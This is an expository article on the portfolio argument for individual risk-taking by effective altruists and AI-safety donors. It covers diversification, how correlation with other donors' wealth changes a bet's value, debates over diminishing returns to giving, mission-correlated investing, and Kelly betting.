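# Portfolio arguments for individual risk-taking and correlated bets in the AI safety movement

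## The argument that a community's many bets make individual risks acceptable

The portfolio argument is about how much risk people should take when they use their money or careers to help others. According to the argument, a member of a large community with a shared cause can accept bets that would be reckless for someone acting alone, because the community makes many other bets and the losses average out. Writers in effective altruism, a movement that looks for unusually good ways to help others, developed the argument from 2012 onwards, at first as career advice. Others have since applied it to investments, to grants and to charities that work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm.

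A software engineer who wants to fund AI safety research might have a secure job whose salary would let her support two researchers. She could instead leave to found a start-up with a 95% chance of failing, which would leave her nothing to give, and a 5% chance of making her rich enough to support a hundred researchers. The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the start-up, that is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0 = 5 researchers, compared with two from the salary. A risk-neutral person chooses the option with the highest expected value, however widely the outcomes vary, and so would found the start-up.

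If she wanted the money for herself, she would have good reason to stay put. Money spent on oneself has sharply diminishing returns, because the first dollars go on rent and food. *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak 2023) explains how diminishing returns lead to risk aversion. If each dollar adds less utility than the last, a person who maximises expected utility will prefer a certain $50 to an even chance of $25 or $75. The average is the same, but the $25 she might lose matters more to her than the $25 she might gain.

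A cause has diminishing returns too, since the best projects tend to get the first money. But one donor usually covers only a short stretch of the curve. Let G(T) be the good that a cause does with total funding T, and let one member add a small sum x. Then

G(T + x) ≈ G(T) + G′(T) · x,

where G′(T) is the good that one further dollar does at the present total. Over so short a stretch the curve is almost a straight line. Doubling x doubles the good it does, and a 5% chance of supporting a hundred researchers is worth about as much as the certainty of supporting five. The cause as a whole may face steep diminishing returns while a single member hardly meets them. The approximation does assume that T stays the same whether the member's bet wins or loses.

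### Diversification and the five premises

Now suppose that many engineers face the same choice. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single bet, which measures how far its outcome typically falls from its average. If n engineers take independent bets, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up, so the total has variance nσ². Dividing the total by n to get the average per engineer divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The standard deviation of the average is therefore σ/√n.

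In the engineer's case σ is 100 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 22 researchers, more than four times the expected value of five. With 400 engineers, σ for the average result falls to about 1.1 researchers per engineer. Together they can expect to support 2,000 researchers, against 800 if they all kept their salaried jobs. Although each engineer will probably fail, the chance that the group supports fewer than 800 researchers is below one in a thousand.

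The result depends on there being many bets. Four such engineers would have an 81% chance of producing nothing. Jack Lewars (2026) makes the same point in *Most donors get risk wrong* about donors who claim a taste for risk but make only a handful of grants a year. If 4% of grants are big successes, a figure he borrows from venture capital, a donor who makes five grants has an 82% chance of no big success. The result also depends on the bets being independent. If the 400 start-ups all succeeded or failed together, the standard deviation of the average would stay at 22, and the researchers would face a 95% chance of no funding.

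Written out in full, the portfolio argument has five premises:

1. The good done depends on the community's total.
2. Each member's stake is small beside that total.
3. Members' bets are largely independent.
4. A failed bet costs no more than its stake.
5. The argument still holds when everyone acts on it.

Conclusion: each member should maximise expected value.

Under Premise 1, the altruistic portfolio matters as a whole, rather than each individual's share of it, because a researcher is equally useful whoever pays the salary. This portfolio includes all the money, careers and projects that people devote to the cause. *The risk of concentrating wealth in a single asset* argues that it can therefore make sense for an altruist to keep shares in a private company that other altruists cannot buy, since those shares diversify the whole portfolio even though they leave their owner exposed.

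Premise 2 justifies the straight-line approximation. It is plausible for the engineer if the field already employs several thousand researchers, but implausible for a billionaire who would supply most of its budget. Premise 3 keeps the rest of the community's money in place when one member's bet fails, which the approximation also requires. It also means that the standard deviation of the community's total grows only with the square root of n.

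Premise 4 is that losses stop at zero. If the engineer fails, she has given up the two researchers her salary would have supported, but nobody else is worse off. The 5% and 95% figures leave out the further losses from a venture that ends in debts to others or a scandal that drives donors away. Premise 5 is easy to overlook because the argument is addressed to one person at a time. One engineer can quit and rely on 399 colleagues with steady salaries, but if all 400 quit, the cause depends entirely on the bets averaging out.

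### Caution about money, about the world and about oneself

People who call an altruist "risk-averse" may mean any of three attitudes. The first is caution about money, which follows from diminishing returns, but according to the portfolio argument a small donor's returns barely diminish. The second is caution about how good the world is, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes even after one measures them in units of good. Buchak defends this as rational. In her example, a trip to the beach has utility 2, 3 or 6, with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so its expected utility is 4, but someone who gives the better outcomes less weight than their probabilities might value it at 3.12. Others think this attitude is irrational, but the portfolio argument doesn't depend on who is right, because when the bets really are independent, the total is nearly certain and there is little to be cautious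 about. The third is caution about making no personal difference, which is the wish to have done some good oneself. An interviewee in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a collection of unattributed career advice, admitted to finding a path unappealing if it would be a waste of time 19 times out of 20, and expected others to neglect such paths for the same reason.

The portfolio argument is strongest against this last attitude. Suppose that three donors can each either save one life for certain or back a project that saves four lives in only one of three equally likely futures, with a different future for each project. A donor who dreads having achieved nothing takes the certain life, and if all three do so, they save three people. If all three backed the risky projects, they would save four people whichever future arrived, so their caution saves one fewer life without making the total any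 more certain. Their caution is still understandable, since people who see no results may lose heart and stop, which also harms the cause.

### The argument since 2012

The engineer's dilemma is an old one in effective altruism, where some people choose "earning to give": they take a better-paid job than they otherwise would and typically donate 20–50% of their salary, according to *Earning to give* by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. Carl Shulman was its director of careers research when he wrote *Salary or startup?* for the organisation in early 2012. His example was Sam, a Google engineer tempted to start a company.

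Shulman's data came from the economists Robert Hall and Susan Woodward, who had followed thousands of American start-ups after they received venture capital. In two thirds of them, the founders' shares ended up worth less than $1 million. About 2% of the companies brought their founders more than $100 million, and these accounted for half of all founders' gains. The average founding team made $9.2 million. Hall and Woodward then calculated what guaranteed sum would be worth as much as this gamble to people with different degrees of caution. For someone with logarithmic utility, who benefits equally from every doubling of money, that sum was $2.0 million. For the most cautious person they considered, it was $0.6 million.

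Shulman saw an opportunity for altruists in the gap between $9.2 million and those smaller sums. A tenth pair of shoes does little for Sam, but a tenth vaccine protects another child, so Sam could often value a $1,000 gift the same as a one-in-ten chance of giving $10,000. The figures make start-ups look somewhat better than they are, because they describe teams rather than single founders and leave out companies that never attract venture capital, as Shulman acknowledged. He also set the condition in premise 2, that the donations must not become "huge relative to the cause". He did not discuss whether many altruists' start-ups might fail in the same year.

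In an essay on financial risk that he last revised in 2016, Brian Tomasik (2013) agreed that altruists can take riskier careers than other people will and so earn a higher average return, but he described limits to this argument. A young charity needs steady money, so its possible funders should be cautious if there are only a few of them. If there are many, one or two will probably get rich. Large sums also do less good per dollar, and Tomasik guessed that $1 billion would do at most 300 to 500 times as much good as $1 million. He thought that two altruists choosing between start-ups should usually join different ones. If each company has a 3% chance of paying $10 million, and money beyond the first $10 million adds little, joining separate companies nearly doubles the chance of at least one success, from 3% to 5.9%.

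Tomasik also credited Paul Christiano with a warning from earlier in 2013 that donors' fortunes rise and fall with the wider economy, though he doubted that the effect was large. The warning applies to start-up founders too. *Should earners to give work at startups instead of big companies?* puts the correlation between start-ups and listed shares at 0.7, where 1 means that they move in perfect step. Its author's best guess was still that more people who earn to give should consider start-up jobs.

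The reasoning soon spread from earning money to giving it away. In *Donating to high-risk high-reward charities*, Eth (2017) listed two AI safety organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, among the riskier charities he had supported, and a commenter pointed readers to Shulman's article. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* then called the community's point of view the "portfolio approach", a name it took from Owen Cotton-Barratt. It advises members to list the best opportunities open to the whole community, work out the ideal spread of people across them, and ask how their own choice could move the community closer to that spread. Because this advice concerns how to allocate people, members can follow it without being risk-neutral. The article also gives them a reason to be careful, since one member's scandal can damage everybody's reputation.

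80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious* tells readers that if thousands of them each pursue a project with a 10% chance of success, hundreds will succeed. This is the diversification result, which relies on the projects being independent. An earlier version of the article warned readers about projects that could do serious harm, but not about bets that fail together. It also said that for someone who plans to give the money away, a 2% chance of $10 billion has about 20 times the impact of a certain $10 million. Its model of ambition was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had pledged his wealth to good causes. *Risk neutrality in EA* (2022) recounts that the FTX Future Fund, which made grants on his behalf, committed $160 million and put AI at the top of its list of causes. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the authorities arrested Bankman-Fried for fraud the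 following month.

The current version of the article no longer holds him up as a model, and it notes that gambles correlated with the stock market are also correlated with other altruists' gambles. It now endorses trading a guaranteed $2 million for a 20% chance of $20 million, but questions whether it is wise to trade a guaranteed $2 billion for a 20% chance of $10 billion. This comparison shows less than it seems to, because the smaller gamble doubles the expected money while the larger one leaves it unchanged, so even slight diminishing returns would rule out the larger one.

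Robert Wiblin, who presents the 80,000 Hours podcast, considered a harder case. In April 2022 he had called it "totally rational" to prefer a 10% chance of donating $15 billion to a certain $1 billion. *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* (Wiblin 2022) withdrew that description. The gamble raises the expected donation to $1.5 billion, so the choice depends on how fast returns diminish. If the first billion does 1 unit of good and each of the next fourteen does an average of a units, the gamble does more expected good when 0.1 × (1 + 14a) is greater than 1, or when a exceeds 0.64. Wiblin thought that $15 billion would multiply the resources of the niche causes Bankman-Fried favoured between two and five times, and that the last grant would probably do less than half as much good per dollar as the first. He leaned towards the certain billion but thought one could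 argue for either. One reader replied that returns fall more slowly than that, and pointed to global health, where a large change in one big funder's budget had barely moved its standard for grants. Wiblin would still choose a 10% chance of $15 million over a certain $1 million, because $15 million spread over several years would add less than 1% to the resources of the fields he had in mind.

He particularly regretted not telling his listeners, nearly all of them small donors, that the advice to be bold was sound for them only if they were not taking the same risks as everyone else in their field. He called this omission "a predictable mistake". Lewars, who advises large donors, now urges them to take more risk with their grants, preferably through funds that make enough grants to survive a high rate of failure, but less risk with the fortunes that fund their giving. Many of these donors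 keep their fortunes in the shares of a single AI company.

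## Why covariance with other donors' money measures a bet's risk

When several donors hold shares in the same company, a fall in its price shrinks all their gifts at once. The straight-line approximation behind the portfolio argument leaves this out because it treats the cause's other money as fixed. To measure a bet's risk to the cause, a donor has to let that money vary too.

Let W be the money that the community will have without the bet, which is now uncertain. Let U(W) be the good that this money does, and let d be the bet's net gain or loss. If d is small beside W, the same approximation holds for each possible value of W, so the bet adds about U′(W) · d, where U′(W) is the good that one further dollar does. Because returns diminish, that dollar does more good when the community is poor. Averaging this amount over everything that might happen gives the value of the bet:

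E[U′(W) · d] = E[U′(W)] · E[d] + Cov(U′(W), d).

Here E is expected value and Cov is covariance, a measure of how much two quantities move together. A risk-neutral donor would count only the first term, the bet's average gain multiplied by the average worth of a dollar. The covariance term adjusts for when the bet pays out. If it pays out when other donors are rich, and a dollar therefore does least good, its covariance with U′(W) is negative, which lowers the bet's value.

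Neither term contains the variance of the bet, which enters only through a further correction, ½E[U″(W) · d²], that depends on the square of the stake. If a donor cuts her stake to a tenth, the expected gain and the covariance also fall to a tenth, but this correction falls to a hundredth. The portfolio argument is therefore right that a small donor can ignore how widely her own results vary, but she still has to consider whether she tends to win when other donors have more money, because cutting her stake doesn't shrink the covariance relative to the expected gain.

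### One bet at three different times

Under logarithmic utility, U(W) = log W and U′(W) = 1/W, so the value of a small bet is E[d/W]. Each possible gain or loss d counts as a fraction of the community's money W at the time.

Suppose that a community will have either $150 million or $50 million, with equal chance. One member can stake $1 million on a venture that returns $2.2 million or nothing, also with equal chance. Her net result is a gain of $1.2 million or a loss of $1 million, which averages out at a gain of $100,000. The value of this bet depends on when it wins:

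| When the bet wins | E[d/W], in $ millions | Value in log units | Equivalent certain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of the others' money | 0.1 × ½(1/150 + 1/50) | +0.0013 | +$100,000 |
| When the others are rich | ½(1.2/150 − 1/50) | −0.006 | −$450,000 |
| When the others are poor | ½(1.2/50 − 1/150) | +0.0087 | +$650,000 |

A 1% rise in the community's money would add roughly 0.01 log units. The odds, the average gain and the standard deviation of $1.1 million are the same in every row, so a donor who looked only at her own prospects could not tell a bet she should refuse from one worth six and a half times its average payoff.

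Even a mild correlation with the community's money can make the bet's value negative. If ρ is that correlation, the value is about 0.0013 − 0.0073ρ, which is negative when ρ exceeds 0.18. At ρ = 0.18, she wins 59% of the time when the other donors are rich and 41% of the time when they are poor, a difference that would be hard to detect in advance. The variance of her own bet matters far less. Including it lowers the value of the independent bet from 0.0013 to 0.0012, and it would cancel the gain only if she staked about $10 million.

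### The effective number of independent bets

Correlation also limits what a community gains by adding more bets. Suppose that n bets each have variance σ² and that any two of them have correlation r. In the variance of their total, each bet contributes σ² and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

Var(average) = σ² · [1 + (n − 1)r] / n = rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n.

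The last term is idiosyncratic risk, which is particular to each bet and fades as n grows. The term rσ² is common risk, and it remains however many bets the community adds. Since n independent bets would have an average with variance σ²/n, the correlated ones diversify only as well as a smaller number of independent bets:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

| Correlation between bets | 10 bets | 100 bets | 1,000 bets | Upper limit (1/r) |
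|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

A hundred bets with a correlation of 0.3 thus diversify only as well as about 3.3 independent ones, and adding another 900 would hardly help. For the 400 engineers who leave their jobs to found start-ups, a correlation of 0.3 would raise the standard deviation of the average result from 1.1 researchers to about 12, while the expected value is only five. Even small correlations matter when there are many bets. At a correlation of 0.01, which few people would notice in any pair of ventures, a thousand bets diversify only as well as 91 independent ones.

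### Why being small is not enough

Donors' results move together partly because donors buy the same assets. In *Risk aversion and investment (for altruists)*, Christiano (2013) estimated that people who are 50% richer tend to give about 50% more. If the average investor does 10% better, any given cause can therefore expect about 10% more money, however many donors it has. He therefore rejected his initial argument that one person's investments are tiny compared with the world's philanthropy, so an altruist should be risk-neutral.

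A typical donor also does well in the same years as the average investor. Christiano explained this with a trade. If two people own different assets with the same expected return, each can reduce her risk by swapping half her holdings for half of the other's. After enough swaps, everybody owns something close to the whole market. A donor who loses 10% in a bad year should expect the other donors to lose about 10% as well.

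Christiano changed his reasoning more than his advice. He still favoured risky investments because he thought that returns to most causes diminish more slowly than logarithmic utility implies, and that shares had historically paid enough to justify their risk even if he was wrong about that. He also suspected that other altruists were investing too cautiously. These claims are all about the cause's money as a whole, so a donor can't establish them by pointing out that her own part is small.

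In *Against much financial risk tolerance*, the economist Philip Trammell (2023) imagines a billionaire who is investing for his own future spending and whose ideal portfolio is 60% shares and 40% bonds. He divides his $1 billion equally among 1,000 managers. If 999 of them hold 60% shares, the last one should do the same. She controls only a thousandth of the money, so her results barely change what a further dollar is worth to him. But she still shouldn't put everything in shares, because her shares will rise and fall with everyone else's.

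The covariance formula explains why. Moving a dollar from bonds to shares is a small bet whose payoff is the difference between the two returns. If the billionaire's overall mix is right, this bet is worth nothing to him:

E[U′(W) · (return on shares − return on bonds)] = 0.

The size of a manager's account does not appear in this condition. If the other managers held too few shares, the left-hand side would be positive and she should put all her money into shares to offset the shortfall; if they held too many, she should hold only bonds. A small donor should therefore compare the actual collective portfolio with the one she thinks is right and invest to narrow the gap. Trammell adds that if the right portfolio is even slightly less risky than effective altruists had been recommending, readers who are small donors should invest "as cautiously as possible". This advice takes the other donors'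 choices as given.

### Start-ups and the two kinds of risk

A small altruist does have reason to take big risks when she has an opportunity that other donors lack. In another of Trammell's examples, only one person can bet on a coin toss that pays slightly more than even money. She should stake only a small part of her wealth if she wants the winnings for herself, but all of it if she is a small donor to a large cause, because the result of the toss is unrelated to how much money the other donors have.

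Start-ups are the closest practical equivalent. A founder would usually like to sell most of her company and spread the proceeds over other investments. Buyers are wary because she may know about a hidden problem or may work less hard once she has sold. She therefore has to keep a large stake, and most people will accept that risk only for a high expected reward. An altruist who cares about the community's total funds can earn the same reward and hardly mind the idiosyncratic risk.

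One commenter on Trammell's essay objected that he had not shown why anyone should earn extra for bearing idiosyncratic risk. Investors who hold small stakes in many start-ups probably don't earn extra for it, because they have already diversified it away. Founders and early employees can't, so the argument is a better reason to found or join a start-up than to buy shares in one.

But start-ups also depend on the wider economy, probably more than most listed companies do. An asset's beta measures this dependence as the percentage by which its value tends to move when the market moves by 1%. Trammell assumes that tech start-ups have a beta above 1 and cites a 2018 study by Døskeland and Strömberg that found such a beta for venture capital, though he notes that some estimates for private companies are lower.

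Suppose that the stock market's annual return has a standard deviation of 16%, that a start-up has a beta of 2, and that its idiosyncratic risk has a standard deviation of 100%. The risk it shares with the market then has a standard deviation of 2 × 16% = 32%. Idiosyncratic risk accounts for 91% of the start-up's total variance, so the founder is right to think that her outcome depends mostly on her own company. If the community has equal stakes in 100 companies like hers, the idiosyncratic variance falls to a hundredth of its previous level, while the common variance does not change. Common risk now accounts for 91% of the portfolio's variance, and the portfolio still has a standard deviation of 34%, about twice that of the stock market.

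A bet can therefore look almost independent to the person making it and still add mostly common risk to the altruistic portfolio. Founding start-ups may still be worthwhile, since the extra reward may outweigh the common risk. But a community with many founders has more of this risk than it would otherwise choose, so Trammell wants its other donors to invest cautiously to offset it.

### How fast returns to philanthropy diminish

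Covariance matters because the worth of a dollar changes with the community's total. How much it matters depends on how fast that worth falls, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion:

η = −W · U″(W) / U′(W).

When the community's money grows by 1%, the good done by an extra dollar falls by about η%. η is 0 if returns don't diminish and 1 under logarithmic utility. The table below shows what other values of η would mean, in general and for the community with $150 million or $50 million.

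| η | Worth of a further dollar after the total doubles | Profit needed per $1 staked if the bet wins only when others are rich |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $1.00 |
| 0.375 | 77% | $1.51 |
| 1 | 50% | $3.00 |
| 2 | 25% | $9.00 |

The example venture makes a profit of $1.20 per dollar when it wins, which is enough only if η is below about 0.17. Even someone who thinks returns diminish much more slowly than logarithmic utility implies should turn it down. People who disagree about η therefore mostly disagree about how much extra a correlated bet has to pay. The correlation would be unimportant only if returns were nearly linear.

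Trammell starts with ordinary households. Most published estimates of η for individuals are well above 1, and a donor who wanted only to support one destitute but otherwise typical household should be as cautious as that household. In practice, large American foundations also take only slightly more investment risk than households, with about 70% of their money in listed and private companies. Trammell calls both arguments very weak. Another commenter suggested discounting the evidence from foundations because the advisers who choose their portfolios may lose their jobs if an unusual one does badly, and so have their own motive to follow convention.

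Many effective altruists start from η = 1 instead, and Trammell rejects their reasons too. One reason is the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets to maximize long-run growth, which he thinks is irrelevant to a donor who wants to maximize expected good. Another is Owen Cotton-Barratt's argument that research has logarithmic returns when nobody knows how hard the problems are. Cotton-Barratt assumed that the problems' difficulty is spread evenly over a logarithmic scale, and Trammell says this amounts to assuming the conclusion.

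Christiano had offered a different reason: he thought that in the long run a person's influence depends on the fraction of the world's wealth she controls. For a small investor that fraction is her money divided by everyone's, so maximising its expected value again means maximising E[d/W], but with W as the world's wealth instead of the community's. Trammell objects that influence may not be proportional to this fraction. People with different aims can make bargains about the future, and they will make the most valuable ones first, so a second 10% of the world's wealth may buy less influence than the first.

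**Evidence from global health.** In 2021, Berger and Favaloro of Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, estimated η at 0.375 for the kind of health programmes that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends. They fitted curves to GiveWell's projections, about which they were quite uncertain. Trammell thinks this estimate measures the wrong thing, because it describes how the value of a grant would fall if health grants rose and nothing else changed. In a market crash, other donors and governments also have less to spend and poor families may earn less, so each remaining dollar becomes more valuable than the estimate implies. Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for altruists, had tried to include such effects in 2020. His very rough estimate put η at 1 or more, perhaps even above 3.

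Peter Favaloro, speaking for himself, replied in the comments. Much of what supports the rural poor is aid, government spending and food that families grow, and he doubted these change much from year to year with share prices. He accepted that the link may be stronger over several decades. But a fund that earns 7% a year and spends 7% a year will have spent about three quarters of its present assets within 20 years, so he thought slow changes should affect only the remaining quarter. He considered it very unlikely that Trammell's correction could raise η from 0.38 to above 1.

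The evidence on whether share prices track the economy is also mixed. Dickens cited research finding that countries with faster economic growth had lower returns on shares. Trammell answered that if the world's shares lost 10% a year for 30 years, he would expect the world to be poorer, and he offered to bet on it. Both could be right, because Dickens's claim compares countries and Trammell's is about the whole world over 30 years.

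For many causes, though, the link is more direct than this exchange suggests. In the formula, all that matters is whether the bet moves with the community's money, and the two can move together without a link through national income. If a cause depends on a few technology fortunes, technology shares are correlated with its funding regardless of how rural Kenya's economy performs.

Favaloro's other argument, based on the variety among causes, is stronger. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, can start with the poorest and easiest to reach and move on to others as its budget grows. Even if η is 1 for every household, it can be much lower for the programme as a whole, because extra money reaches new households instead of going to the same ones.

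Trammell has a model of this effect. He ranks causes from the most neglected to the least, and assumes that their existing funding rises along the ranking in proportion to pᵅ, where p is a cause's place and α sets the shape of the curve. The donor fills the most neglected causes up to a common level, as water fills a basin, and reaches new ones as the level rises. If each cause has the same η, her overall coefficient is

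η · α / (1 + α).

When existing funding rises in a straight line, α is 1 and the coefficient is halved. Trammell agreed that this consideration could decide the question by itself, though he was not convinced that it outweighed the volatility of effective altruist funding. The benefit is smaller for donors committed to AI safety, who have only the variety within that field, than for those willing to switch between global health, animal welfare and AI safety.

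**Existential risk.** No good public estimate of η exists for work on catastrophes that could end civilisation, so Trammell used a simple model. Let b be the risk of catastrophe without any spending, and suppose that each unit of spending multiplies the risk by p, a number below 1. After x units, the chance of survival is 1 − b · pˣ. Differentiating twice gives

η = x · log(1/p).

Trammell's appendix divides by the logarithm where it should multiply, but his conclusion that η can take any positive value still holds. The corrected formula is η = −log(pˣ), where pˣ is the fraction of the original risk that remains. If all spending so far has removed a tenth of the risk, η is about 0.1. It is 0.7 if spending has removed half the risk, and 1 if it has removed 63%. In this model, a donor who believes that AI safety work has barely begun to reduce the danger should be close to risk-neutral about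 money. One of Trammell's critics dismissed the model as unrealistic, and it does leave out the tendency for the best projects to get money first, which would make η higher.

**From η to a portfolio.** Writers who want altruists to hold more shares often rely on a formula by the economist Robert Merton. In his model, the best fraction of a portfolio to hold in shares is

(μ − r) / (η · σ²),

where μ is the expected return on shares, r is the return on a safe asset and σ is the standard deviation of the return on shares. This is the covariance rule again: an investor buys shares until their extra return, μ − r, equals η times their covariance with everything she owns. Trammell uses 6% for μ, 1% for r and 14% for σ. A portfolio with 60% in shares then corresponds to an η of 4.25. With η at 1, the formula recommends 255%, which means borrowing heavily to buy shares, and at 0.375 it recommends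 680%.

People's saving habits suggest that their η is only moderately above 1, so by this formula they hold far too few shares. Economists call this mismatch the equity premium puzzle. Some altruists have concluded that most people invest too cautiously. Trammell thinks the model leaves out good reasons for caution, several of which also apply to donors. Share prices crash more often than they jump by the same proportion. A charity that loses its funding also has to dismiss staff and move to a smaller office, and it can't recover those losses when the money returns.

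Dickens also argued that a young movement can afford to take risks with its present investments because they are a small part of its lifetime wealth. Most of the money it will ever have belongs to people who haven't joined it yet. This argument works if future donations are as dependable as a salary, but Trammell thinks they are closer to a volatile share, because causes go out of fashion and many new donors to effective altruism are founders of technology companies. If so, future donations are a reason to hold more bonds now. A commenter replied that if the movement turns out to be a passing fad, its projects were probably worth less than its members believed, so a shortage of money would matter less.

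Trammell guesses, with wide uncertainty, that effective altruists should invest about as boldly as ordinary foundations do. Favaloro agrees that they should be fairly conservative, but he thinks η is below 1 and doesn't trust models like these to set the level of risk. The case for a low η is good in global health and for donors who can move between causes. In AI safety, both sides rely mainly on judgement.

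### Mission-correlated investing

The worth of a dollar to a cause can change for reasons other than the amount of money available. A new disease makes health research more urgent, for example, and a new law can open up projects that were impossible before. Jonathan Harris, a financial economist, built this into a general theory. A donor's future impact is her money multiplied by the good that each dollar does, so its expected value is again a product of two averages plus a covariance. *When to diversify?* (2022), which Harris wrote with a co-author, calls the covariance a "mission-correlated return" and calculates it as

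correlation × volatility of the investment × volatility of impact per dollar,

where volatility means the standard deviation over a year and impact per dollar is measured relative to its average. The result is a percentage that a donor can add to an investment's ordinary expected return.

The co-authors thought that the largest such returns would usually be negative and would come from holding what other donors already hold. In their main example, 30% of the effective altruism community's money is in a single risky asset. If this asset has a volatility of 50% and is uncorrelated with the other 70%, its covariance with the community's total is 0.3 × 0.5² = 7.5% a year. With η at 1, another donor should buy it only if she expects it to return at least 7.5 percentage points a year more than an uncorrelated investment. With η at 0.375, the minimum is 2.8 points.

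A donor's investment risk depends on how returns correlate with impact per dollar. In *Mission correlation more than just hedging*, Harris warns against confusing impact per dollar with whether the world is in a good or bad state. A commenter gave the example of a company that makes meat substitutes. If people keep eating a lot of meat, its shares do badly, but persuading people to change their diet may be unusually cheap. An animal charity that held the shares would then have less money just when it could achieve the most with it. Donors can instead look for investments that do well when impact per dollar is high. *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing* suggests that altruists should eventually put 5–20% of their portfolio into such investments, after adjusting for risk. For now, it gives priority to earning a better return for the risk altruists already take.

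Harris developed the theory in two working papers. *A Framework for Investing with Altruism* combines financial returns, the direct effects of an investment and Harris's "mission-correlated premia" in one measure. *Investing for Impact in General Equilibrium* (Harris 2021) models an economy in which some investors are altruists, who depart substantially from the market portfolio only for the opportunities with the greatest impact. For many of these altruists, correlation with their mission may be the main reason to invest differently from other investors.

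Harris also saw that the theory might make little practical difference. When he asked for comments in *Seeking feedback on new EA-aligned economics paper*, one reader proposed that altruists should maximise the expected logarithm of the whole community's wealth. A small donor would then be nearly risk-neutral about her own money but would avoid assets correlated with the big donors' holdings, which at the time meant Facebook shares and cryptocurrency. Harris replied that the big donors' combined portfolio was roughly the world market, so a small donor avoiding correlation with it would have to avoid market risk about as much as a selfish investor worried about her own losses. He concluded that this leads "back to square one", an ordinary portfolio.

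His reply is correct if the big donors hold something like the market, and it allows for exceptions, such as assets that respond to changes in technology or government policy. But the example in *When to diversify?* assumes much more concentrated holdings. *The risk of concentrating wealth in a single asset* estimates that if effective altruists have about $30 billion in overly concentrated investments, diversifying could be worth as much as $1 billion a year in extra donations. If most of a cause's money is in one company, a small donor who buys the whole market still adds a little to that position. She would do better to leave out that company and others whose prices tend to move with its price.

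## Kelly betting and linear betting with a shared pool of money

A bet can be worth some of a community's money but not all of it. The best-known rule for deciding how much to stake comes from John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire while he can still bet at the original odds. If the wire is never wrong, he should stake everything on every game. Kelly worked out how much the gambler should stake if some of the messages are wrong.

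### The Kelly fraction

Suppose that a coin pays even money and wins 60% of the time. A gambler starts with V₀ and stakes the same fraction f of his money on every toss, so a win multiplies his money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After W wins and L losses he has

V = V₀ · (1 + f)^W · (1 − f)^L.

Over many tosses he will win about 60% of the time, so the logarithm of his money grows by an average of

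g(f) = 0.6 · log(1 + f) + 0.4 · log(1 − f)

per toss. This growth rate peaks where its derivative is zero, which happens when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), or f = 0.2. The Kelly criterion therefore tells him to stake 20% of whatever he has at the time. At that stake g is 0.0201, and his money typically grows by about 2% a round.

For other odds, the Kelly fraction is the average profit per dollar staked, divided by the odds. In *The Kelly Criterion*, Lynn compares the coin with a loaded die that pays 5 to 1 and wins 20% of the time. Both earn an average of 20 cents per dollar, but the gambler should stake only 4% of his money on the die because he will lose much more often. The engineer's start-up is even less likely to pay off, with an average profit of 1.5 times her stake at odds of 49 to 1. Its Kelly fraction is 3.1%, so her stake of two researchers' salaries is within the limit for any community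 that can pay for at least about 65 researchers.

Ten tosses of the coin show what a gambler gains and loses by betting more than the Kelly amount. Each figure is a multiple of the starting money.

| Fraction staked each time | Average after ten tosses | Median after ten tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| 20% (Kelly) | 1.48 | 1.22 |
| 40% | 2.16 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 6.19 | 0 |

A gambler who stakes everything each time has by far the highest expected value, 1.2¹⁰ or 6.2 times his starting money. He has a 0.6% chance of winning ten times in a row and ending with 1,024 times his starting money, and a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing.

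Even a Kelly bettor's average depends heavily on luck if the game is long enough. Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, calculated that someone who starts with $25 and makes 300 Kelly bets on this coin will end with a mean of $3.2 million but a median of about $10,500. They also gave 61 people, mostly finance students and young professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated version. They told the players the odds and capped winnings at $250. A steady stake of 10% to 20% would have reached the cap 95% of the time, but only 21% of the players got there and 28% went bust. Eighteen players staked everything on a single toss. This suggests that people can know the odds of a bet without knowing how much to stake on it. It is poor evidence that people are risk-neutral, since two thirds of the players also bet on tails at some point.

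### Samuelson's objection

Kelly proved that in an endless game, someone who bets his fraction will almost surely get ahead of someone who bets any other fixed fraction, and stay ahead. He did not say that everyone should want this. He wrote that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the case for staking everything depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke.

He also described a gambler who should ignore the rule because his wife lets him bet one dollar a week but won't let him reinvest his winnings. This gambler should choose the bet with the highest expected value. A small donor who puts part of her salary into a risky project each year is in a similar position, because she has a new stake every year and her results hardly change what the community can stake next time.

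The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades against Kelly's rule as general advice. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, first published in 1979, Samuelson (2011) accepted that a Kelly bettor will almost surely beat "me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk". But someone who will probably finish with less money may still have chosen the better gamble by his own standards, if he cares enough about the rare outcomes.

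Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, recounts an example from Samuelson's letters. An asset either quadruples or falls to a quarter of its value, with equal chance. Harriet, who is cautious and has an η of 2, invests two ninths of her money. Dick has logarithmic utility and follows Kelly, so he invests half. Tom, whose η is 0.5, invests everything. Tom's typical wealth never grows, because each quadrupling cancels one fall to a quarter, but his average wealth more than doubles every period. If Dick persuaded the other two to copy him, both would be worse off by their own standards, however long they kept investing.

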